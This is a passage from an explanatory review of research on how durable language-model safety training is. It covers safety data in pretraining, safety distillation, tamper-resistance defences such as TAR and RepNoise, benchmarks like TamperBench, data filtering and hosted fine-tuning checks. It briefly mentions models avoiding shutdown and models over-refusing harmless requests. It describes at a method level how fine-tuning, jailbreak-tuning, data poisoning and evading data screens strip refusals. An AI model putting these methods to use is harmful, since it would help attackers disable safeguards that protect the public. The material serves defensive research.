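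The models that did best after fine-tuning were also the ones with the most safety data. Starting at 0% leaves all 600 billion tokens for the mixture that contains the safety data, while starting at 20% leaves 480 billion and starting at 60% leaves 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the amount of data can't explain everything, because models with more safety data were not always safer. That argument is fair for the results before fine-tuning, where starting at 20% beat starting at 0%, but weaker for the results afterwards, where the two best starts had the most data. The difference between those two may also be due to chance, since the error bands come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining.

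### The same data at different times

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) came much closer to isolating the effect of timing. Its safety data are short first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, in which an assistant comments on a document based on a written set of values called a constitution. Another language model wrote these reflections for about 10% of the pretraining documents. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless.

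One version of the model was trained on these reflections throughout pretraining, from the first token ("token zero"). Another was trained on them only in the last stage, when the learning rate falls. This late version had already been trained on the same documents without the reflections, so the documents then appeared again, but only the reflections counted towards the loss. Both versions therefore learned from the same tokens, and both had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations.

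The early version was better at following the values. Minder and colleagues tested this partly with moral dilemmas in which an AI system can choose a risky action, such as deceiving someone. With 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of pretraining, the early version chose the risky action about 4 points less often than the late one. With 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the gap was about 19 points. On the harder questions of a test about the constitution, the early version's lead grew from about 7 points at the smaller size to 14 at the larger. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but small experiments may well understate how much starting early helps a model follow the values.

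Late reflections were enough, however, to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its refusals. At both model sizes, the late version resisted them as well as the early one or slightly better.

To test the effect of further training, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse at following the values, but those with early reflections still followed them better than the others. On direct harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and starting early gave no clear protection. When the researchers mixed 3,000 examples from the original safety training into the chemistry data, the attack success rate was about 2% for every model.

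The early models' lasting lead on values is weaker evidence for the timing view than it seems. They were ahead before the chemistry training, so they could have lost as much as the others and still stayed ahead. But another experiment also suggests that values are harder to remove than refusals. Removing the internal direction associated with refusal broke every model's refusals, but the early models kept their lead on values.

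This experiment is the best test so far of whether timing matters for refusal, and the result is negative. An important limitation is that the reflections express general values and mostly don't refuse a user's request. All the models learned to refuse requests in chats at the same late point, during post-training. The experiment therefore shows that learning values early does not protect refusals learned late. Refusals learned early might still last longer than those learned late, but nobody has yet tested this with equal amounts of data.

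Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) also kept the amount of data the same in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, but they used very small networks that they could train many times. They invented a language of short personal profiles with rules about which details can go together, such as a rule that anyone called Bob must be a builder. For some networks, 40% of the sentences broke a rule throughout pretraining. For others, the share rose steadily from 5% to 80%, for about the same total. They then trained all the networks only on sentences that followed the rules, as a stand-in for safety training.

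Afterwards, both groups of networks almost always followed the rules when they wrote freely. But when given the beginning of a sentence to which a rule applied, the networks that had started with mostly correct sentences gave less probability to endings that broke the rule than the other group did. The order of training therefore mattered, and what the networks learned first had more influence, even though these networks had seen the most bad examples just before the final stage.

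A related experiment by Bruijns and colleagues suggests why. They trained networks on two simple copying tasks and later taught them to refuse one. Networks that had learned the tasks mostly one after the other could learn to refuse only that task, but networks that had learned both together often refused both for a while. The first group had partly separate circuits for the two tasks, while the second used a single circuit for both. This fits Feng and colleagues' idea that later training is less likely to damage a skill that has its own features.

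The two experiments show that the order of pretraining data can make later safety training more precise. Neither applied unrelated fine-tuning after the safety stage, so they did not test whether the safety training lasts.

### Safety that arrives late

If timing were essential, a model could not acquire lasting refusals after pretraining. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Native Safety Travel?* by using the safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues as a teacher. The student was SmolLM2-1.7B, which has the same design but ordinary pretraining.

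The student writes its own continuation of a prompt from the safety pretraining data. At each position, the teacher computes which token it would expect next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss is

$$L = 0.7\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\Big] + 0.3\; L_{\text{chat}},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and the teacher's next-token probabilities after the first $t - 1$ tokens of the student's text. $L_{\text{chat}}$ is the usual loss on post-training conversations, which keeps the student useful as an assistant.

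Shang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary safety post-training and with two variations, one in which the teacher had received only safety post-training and one in which the student learned from texts that the safety-pretrained teacher had written. The attack success rates (ASRs) are averages over four sets of harmful requests, measured before and after fine-tuning on GSM8K.

| Model | Before | After | Rise |
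|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained model, after post-training | 0.16% | 0.80% | 0.64 |
| Student, ordinary safety post-training | 2.58% | 14.16% | 11.58 |
| Student, safety-pretrained teacher | 0.16% | 5.16% | 5.00 |
| Student, post-trained teacher | 1.78% | 15.82% | 14.04 |
| Student, texts by the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 15.16 |

Measured by the rise in attack success rate (ASR), the student with the safety-pretrained teacher gained about three fifths of the teacher's advantage over ordinary post-training. The student had finished pretraining before the experiment began, so its own early training can't explain the gain. This is strong evidence that a model can have longer-lasting refusals without early safety data.

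The teacher did have early safety data, and a teacher without such data passed on nothing that lasted. This gives the timing view some support, and it suggests that safety pretraining teaches something that ordinary post-training does not. But if another model can learn the same thing late, the content of the training matters more than its timing.

The failed variations suggest what that might be. Suppose the student has begun a harmful answer and gives the next harmful word a probability of 0.9, while the teacher gives it 0.1, and both give the remaining probability to a single harmless word. The KL divergence at that position is about 1.76, which is a strong training signal. A student that learns only from the teacher's texts rarely gets this signal, because the teacher seldom begins harmful answers. Shang and colleagues found that the successful method lowered the probability of harmful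 words in the middle of an answer almost to the teacher's level, while ordinary post-training hardly changed that probability.

This resembles the recovery training by Qi and colleagues, which removed most of the damage from benign fine-tuning. Both methods extend safe behavior beyond the first few words of a reply, and both do so late in training. Safety pretraining may work for the same reason, since it teaches a model about harm throughout a text and not only at the start of a reply. If so, the shallow-alignment view would explain these results better than the timing view.

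However, the transfer worked less well for students from another model family. For Llama-3-8B, the ASR after fine-tuning was 11.86%, compared with 16.66% after ordinary post-training. The transfer also gave little protection against harmful data. When unsafe examples replaced 20% or more of the mathematics problems, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than one with ordinary post-training. The safety-pretrained model was safer, with an ASR of 23.2% when 20% of the examples were unsafe and 40.8% when 40% were. Its advantage could come from the earlier training or from the much larger amount of safety data. All of these results depend on a single teacher.

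Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, compared early and late data for a different behaviour. They wrote millions of documents in which AI systems face a temptation, such as avoiding shutdown, and choose the right action. They added these documents to the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, then asked the models to choose between good and bad actions in similar scenarios. Adding the documents throughout pretraining lowered the share of bad choices from 45% to 9%, measured before post-training.

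After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout pretraining made bad choices 13.2% of the time. Another model was trained on them only in a short extra stage after pretraining, with about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, and made bad choices 15.2% of the time. The first model's training included the documents earlier and in greater quantity, but it did only two points better, so neither timing nor amount seems to have mattered much here.

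Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The share of bad choices hardly changed, whether or not the models had been trained on the documents. They conclude that the effect of the documents is robust, but we can't tell from this whether pretraining made the behaviour more durable, because the fine-tuning hardly affected it in either group. When they fine-tuned the models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all of the models became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixtures gave consistent protection.

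### Amount and variety

Li and colleagues make the most explicit case for variety. In 100 billion tokens of pretraining text, they inserted a short label after every passage of up to about 100 words, classifying it as safe or unsafe. The text ended after an unsafe label, so the model learned to stop there. The post-training answers contained the same kind of labels. For comparison, they trained a second model with labels only in post-training.

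One model had labels in pretraining, while the other learned the labelling habit only in post-training. Both were about equally robust after benign fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning quickly erased the habit in the model that had learned it only in post-training. It lasted longer in the model with labels in pretraining. That model also recognised 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the other. Li and colleagues attribute this to the much broader range of contexts in pretraining.

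They may be right, but the comparison changes timing, amount and variety together. The results also depended on two measures that the company running the fine-tuning would have to take. In the main tests, the researchers added about 30 post-training examples to the fine-tuning data and made every answer begin with a label. Without these measures, their model's attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.5% after harmful fine-tuning.

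Other evidence on variety is mixed. In small models, Minder and colleagues added reflections only to harmful documents or only to harmless ones. Both versions followed the constitution less well and were easier to jailbreak than the version with reflections on both, though restricting the documents may also have reduced the number of reflections. In the experiment by Shang and colleagues, the student that learned from the teacher's texts drew on the same varied safety data as the successful student, but its refusals did not last, so varied contexts are evidently not enough by themselves.

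None of these studies isolates the effect of the variety or amount of safety data. Two of them isolate timing reasonably well, but Minder and colleagues found no benefit from starting earlier for refusals after later training, and Bruijns and colleagues did not test for one. A better experiment would put the same refusals into pretraining either early or late, and separately vary how many there are and how many kinds of text they appear in. It would then fine-tune every model on the same harmless data and measure refusals.

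Early safety data also needs post-training that fits it. Li and colleagues trained a model with labels in pretraining but ordinary post-training. When they gave it the beginning of a harmful answer, it continued the answer in 65% of cases, about the same as a model that had never seen a label (64%). A model trained with labels in both stages did so in 7% of cases. Similarly, the reflections that Minder and colleagues added early in training improved choices in the dilemmas only if the post-training answers were in the same style.

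Safe pretraining text doesn't guarantee a safe model either. Li and colleagues built an artificial world of invented drugs and their effects, in which the only unsafe behaviour was telling someone which drug would cause a given harm. They pretrained small models on different versions of the facts, then fine-tuned them on benign data. A model whose pretraining data contained no direct answers to unsafe requests still answered 43% of them, because it could infer the answers from harmless facts. A model pretrained with the unsafe statements rewritten as warnings answered 62%. With safety labels added, the model answered 2%. The type of safety data can therefore matter a great deal even when all of it comes early.

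### What it costs

Adding safety data to pretraining seems to do little harm to general ability. Maini and colleagues' models averaged 42.9% on nine standard tests when pretrained with rewritten text, refusals and moral education, and 42.8% without them. Sam and colleagues found slightly higher scores with early safety data (37.2%) than with none (36.1%). Li and colleagues report a loss of less than one point, and Tice and colleagues report losses of two to four points, with the largest when the safety data appeared throughout pretraining.

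Shang and colleagues report much worse results for the safety-pretrained model, which averaged 27.4% on their tests, compared with 48.0% for SmolLM2 after ordinary safety post-training. They present the lower score as a drawback of safety pretraining, but that is probably a mistake. On MMLU, the safety-pretrained model scored 26.6% and the model that Maini and colleagues trained on ordinary web text scored only 27.4%, while SmolLM2 scored about 50%. The gap between the safety-pretrained model and SmolLM2 must therefore come mostly from other differences in how they were trained.

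Refusing too much is a more serious concern. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests on their own test, but Minder and colleagues found that the released model refused 33.2% of harmless requests. When they replaced its post-training with their own, the model refused only 17.3% but complied with more harmful requests. The original post-training was therefore responsible for much of the excess refusal and some of the safety.

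The main drawback of starting safety training during pretraining is the computing time. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. A developer who is pretraining a model anyway only has to make the safety data, but that can mean rewriting 100 billion tokens or writing reflections on 51 million documents. A developer who starts from an existing model would have to pretrain it again, and so would anyone who later finds a fault in the early data. Later methods avoid repeating pretraining. The extra stage that Tice and colleagues added after pretraining used only one billion tokens, and Minder and colleagues needed 3,000 old safety examples to preserve refusals during chemistry training.

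## Whether any safeguard survives a deliberate attempt to remove it

Safety data in pretraining helped refusals survive training on mathematics, but protected them less well once some of the fine-tuning examples were unsafe. An attacker who has the weights can choose data and settings specifically to remove refusals, whereas a careless user damages them as a side effect of training for some other purpose. The attacker can train only on harmful examples, raise the learning rate, run more steps, and start again from the original weights if the result is poor.

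A defence that usually works is useful against accidents but weak against attackers, who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of removing a safeguard, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why the protection has to be in the weights

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access controls and input and output filters cannot protect a model that anyone can download and run. The constraints on fine-tuning described earlier don't help either, because they work only if the user cooperates. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that a developer cannot recall the copies if a problem appears after release. It also reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

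What remains is tamper resistance, meaning how well a safeguard survives someone who has the weights and is trying to remove it. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, define it by the number of training steps that an attack needs. If $g(\theta_t)$ measures how harmful the model is after $t$ steps and $\phi$ is the most harm that the developer will accept, the defence should make

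$$T = \min\{t : g(\theta_t) > \phi\}$$

as large as possible. They also require that the model stay useful, that the defence work against harmful data it has not seen, and that honest users can still fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. The last requirement is awkward because both kinds of user run the same training program.

This definition measures how hard a safeguard is to remove, and doesn't require that removal be impossible. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them difficult.

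### Simulating the attack during training

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to build resistance by including attacks in the safety training. Their method, called TAR (for Tampering Attack Resistance), starts from a model that already has some safeguard and runs two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker, fine-tuning a copy of the current weights for 64 steps. The outer loop checks how well the safeguard has survived in that copy, then adjusts the original weights so that it will survive better next time. For dangerous knowledge, they ran the outer loop 750 times. The training minimises

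$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the safeguard still works in them. The second term protects ordinary ability:

$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big].$$

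For harmless text $x$, it adds the usual prediction loss to the squared change in the model's internal activity $h$ since this training began.

To withhold dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues used negative entropy for $L_{\text{TR}}$. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. With four tokens, it is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each. TAR is therefore designed to make the attacked copy spread its probability more evenly when it predicts text on the dangerous subject. To protect refusals, the team used a preference-training loss instead.

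The outer loop must estimate how a small change in the original weights would alter the copy 64 steps later. Computing this exactly is impractical, so TAR assumes that the copy shifts by the same amount as the original, which can be far off. Suppose the model has one weight, and each simulated step moves it a tenth of the remaining distance towards the attacker's target. After 64 steps, only $0.9^{64}$, or about 0.1%, of any shift in the starting point is left, but the approximation treats the whole shift as if it remained. A real network has many possible end points, so its starting point matters more than in this example. Still, the method does not guarantee resistance to attacks that differ from the simulated ones.

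The first results for knowledge looked very good. Tamirisa and colleagues applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. They ran up to 28 fine-tuning attacks, which lasted 500 steps by default and up to 5,000 in some cases. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the "after" figures are averages over the attacks. Guessing would score about 25%. RMU is an older method for removing knowledge. The last two columns show general knowledge in other subjects before any attack.

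| Subject | No defence | TAR, before | TAR, after | RMU, after | General, no defence | General, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 46.0 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 42.2 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

The model paid for this with general ability. In the biosecurity version, it lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing in unrelated subjects.

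TAR was much less effective at protecting refusal. After fine-tuning attacks, the defended model had an average attack success rate of 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its MT-Bench score for conversation had also fallen from 8.1 to 6.3. So even in the results first reported, an attacker could get the model to comply with most harmful requests.

### Turning harmful text into noise

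Representation noising, or RepNoise, does not simulate an attack. Rosati and colleagues reasoned that safety training leaves the model's harmful abilities in place and only routes around them, which is why fine-tuning recovers them so quickly. They tried to remove the information that an attacker would build on. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly classes RepNoise with defences that aim to make harmful information unrecoverable, rather than only to keep the outputs safe. The loss has three parts:

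$$L = L_{\text{harmless}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{noise}} - \beta\, L_{\text{harmful}}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's abilities. The last term is the loss on harmful answers with a minus sign, so training makes those answers less likely. The middle term pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise in every layer. In theory, it is a KL divergence from a standard normal distribution. If one unit's activity has a mean of 3 and a variance of 1, the divergence is 4.5, and it falls to zero when the mean is zero if the variance stays at 1. If every harmful prompt produced the same noise, later layers could not distinguish the prompts.

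Rosati and colleagues could not compute that divergence directly, so they measured how much a sample of activity differs from a sample of noise. Making this difference small is a weaker requirement. If one prompt always sets a unit to $+1$ and another always sets it to $-1$, the values together look like coin flips, yet each value identifies the prompt that produced it. Activity can therefore resemble noise and still carry the information that the method is supposed to remove.

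Researchers applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7B-Chat, then fine-tuned it on 10,000 harmful examples at three learning rates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model's harmfulness rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the defended model's reached only 0.12 or 0.13. RepNoise hardly changed the model's general ability (45% on MMLU instead of 46%), and the defended model learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did.

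The defence depended on training the early layers. When the researchers froze the first ten layers while applying it, a weak attack raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 when they trained every layer. Training that only made harmful answers less likely changed mostly the last layers and gave much less protection. Depth here refers to the model's layers, whereas in the shallow-alignment view it refers to positions in the answer, but in both cases the shallower change was easier to undo.

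Ordinary safety training did not help. Rosati and colleagues trained one copy of the model on up to 10,000 more refusals, and after the weakest attack it scored 0.75 for harmfulness, compared with 0.47 for the model without that extra training. This is a single comparison, but it resembles the rebound that Ji and colleagues reported, in which models with more safe training ended up less safe.

According to the paper, stronger attacks could still defeat RepNoise, and its protection did not carry over well to harmful questions from a different collection.

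### What happened to the claims of durability

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the released TAR and RepNoise models and found that the claims made for them depended heavily on details of the evaluation. The original RepNoise code had no randomness, so each test had only one possible result. When they added randomness, the scores varied widely over five runs, and at two of the three learning rates the worst run was about as harmful as the undefended model. For TAR, they repeated three of the original biosecurity tests. The published accuracies were near guessing in two tests and about 45% in the third, but the highest of five runs was above 60% in all three. The published figures were not wrong, since they fell within the range of the new ones, but there were too few of them to show what a persistent attacker could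 achieve.

Simple variations on the original tests have defeated several defences of this kind.

Averages hid part of the problem in the original experiments on TAR, where two of the 28 attacks largely succeeded and most of the others were similar to one another. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and two raise it to 65%. The average is 29.7%, which looks like a successful defence, but an attacker needs only one of the two. Qi and colleagues argue for reporting the worst case, and for making claims as limited as the ratings on burglary-resistant safes. One such rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes.

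The tests had also missed side effects. The newer TAR model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%. An earlier version seemed to have lost its dangerous knowledge, but it scored above 45% when the researchers changed the prompt format and read its full answers instead of checking only which option letter it ranked highest. TAR even weakened refusal. The original model fulfilled 22.2% of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, the newer TAR model 32.2% and the earlier one 58.3%. TAR is itself a round of fine-tuning, which makes this result less surprising.

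Neither method had removed what it was meant to remove, and this is the result that bears most on the theory. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models on data without the restricted material, and much of the lost ability came back. Training cannot restore a fact that is in neither the data nor the weights, so the information must still have been in the weights, which counts against the defence. Zheng and colleagues used the same reasoning to conclude that their model had kept the biographies it seemed to have forgotten.

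### Twenty-one models under the same attacks

Defences were hard to compare while each paper chose its own attacks. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, including five variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence. They used nine kinds of tampering: two of benign fine-tuning, six of harmful fine-tuning, and one that alters a model's internal activity while it runs. For each model and attack, they searched 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. This limit excludes models that comply with everything but can no longer give useful answers.

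Replies were scored with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how specific and convincing a harmful answer is as well as whether the model refused. Every model had a worst-case score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no added defence had worst-case scores between 0.86 and 0.90.

The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had similar average scores, so an attacker can do nearly as well without picking the best one. A form of jailbreak-tuning, which combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, had the highest average, 0.84, and was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models. Plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 when all weights were trained and 0.81 with LoRA, and the rest averaged between 0.76 and 0.79.

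TAR was the most resistant of the five defended variants in the worst case, scoring 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. But even before tampering, its MMLU-Pro score was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original model. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Another variant, CRL, kept its general ability and did somewhat better than the undefended model after benign fine-tuning (0.26 against 0.35), but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks.

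Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. Four defences changed the average score under malicious attack by no more than 0.04 on two of the models. Two others lowered the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to 7–9%, about what guessing would give, and still left harmfulness at 0.70 or above. TAR reduced the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

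In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 for harmfulness and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families. Post-training had no consistent effect. The post-trained Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 under malicious attack, compared with 0.84 for its pretrained version, but post-trained Llama 3 models usually ended up more harmful than the pretrained ones, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

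Keeping the worst of 40 results tends to overstate the harm a little, because the highest score is more likely to include an upward scoring error. It is still the right choice for a question about attackers, since an attacker can search in the same way. Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the wider literature. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning steps or more, while outside testers have found that the best defences last only several hundred. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of harmful fine-tuning before release.

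### Knowledge that the model never had

The safeguard most resistant to removal so far is leaving dangerous material out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A milder version used a small classifier in the last stage of training to keep harmless documents that the blocklist would have dropped. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

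They then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subject. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training defences they tested. Benign fine-tuning on encyclopedia articles left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text.

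An attacker has to add less to undo refusal than to supply missing knowledge. A model that refuses usually has everything it needs to comply, so fine-tuning only has to make it comply instead of refusing. Because this is a single general change, ten examples about some harmful requests can affect how the model responds to all the others. Learning some facts doesn't teach a model the others in this way. If Zheng and colleagues' model had never been trained on the biographies, retraining would have taught it only the answers it was shown.

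For the same reason, filtering can't make refusal durable. O'Brien and colleagues tested the safety-pretraining models from Maini and colleagues and found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to attack than the unfiltered ones. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with requests. A developer could hardly filter out the ability to help with fraud, which mostly requires writing a persuasive letter. Cybersecurity knowledge is also hard to filter out because attackers and defenders need much of the same information. The results also depend on how developers carry out the filtering, and Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss.

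A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in models that had not been tampered with, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied information together. How much this matters is unsettled. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper may gain little from a model that only repeats what it says. But human experts search better than novices, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody has directly tested whether large models that know a subject also search better than those that don't.

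The evidence has other limits. The models were weak by current standards, had not been post-trained as assistants, and were tested only on knowledge questions. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original biology questions, so the researchers had to remove many that a model could guess.

Training for 10,000 steps isn't a large obstacle either. Casper and colleagues estimate that attacks of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, or roughly $100 if each chip costs $3 an hour. Almost any attacker could afford either. The data might be harder to get, although this isn't a bottleneck for removing refusals. Making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous material should require more expertise than a harmless substitute. Both papers leave open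 whether this would stop anyone.

### What a hosted service can add

A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers keeps the weights, so it has options that a developer of open models lacks. It can screen the customer's data, limit the training settings, apply a constraint during training, and test the new model before the customer can use it. Afterwards, it can filter requests and replies, suspend an account, or withdraw the model.

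Weak defences are also more useful when the attacker's training is limited. Hossain and colleagues tested a milder attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. A defence called Booster, with its settings tuned against this attack, lowered the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. On the pretrained Llama-3-8B, it lowered the score only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, models scored 0.82 or more with every version of the defences in this comparison.

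Screening the data works best against openly harmful examples. It misses data that do damage without looking harmful, such as the identity-changing conversations from 2023. Hossain and colleagues note that customers can also design data to get past moderation. Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting such data as an unsolved problem.

Even a fairly good screen for poisoned examples gives incomplete protection, because an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fitted a curve that gives a predicted attack success rate of 84% for 40 poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000. Removing half of them lowers the predicted rate only to 49%, while removing three quarters lowers it to 7%. Better screening is therefore well worth having, but an attacker may be able to submit more examples to make up for those removed.

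If the screen wrongly flags one harmless example in a thousand, an honest customer with 100,000 examples will get about 100 false alarms. The provider then has to accept datasets with some flags or turn away most large customers.

Testing a model after fine-tuning doesn't depend on recognising bad data, and it also catches accidental damage. Running the same harmful requests before and after fine-tuning would have exposed nearly all the large drops in refusal in the 2023 experiments. It would not expose a backdoor, because the provider doesn't know the trigger. A filter on the model's replies could still catch the harmful answer when someone uses the trigger, so the provider has to keep checking replies after the model is in use.
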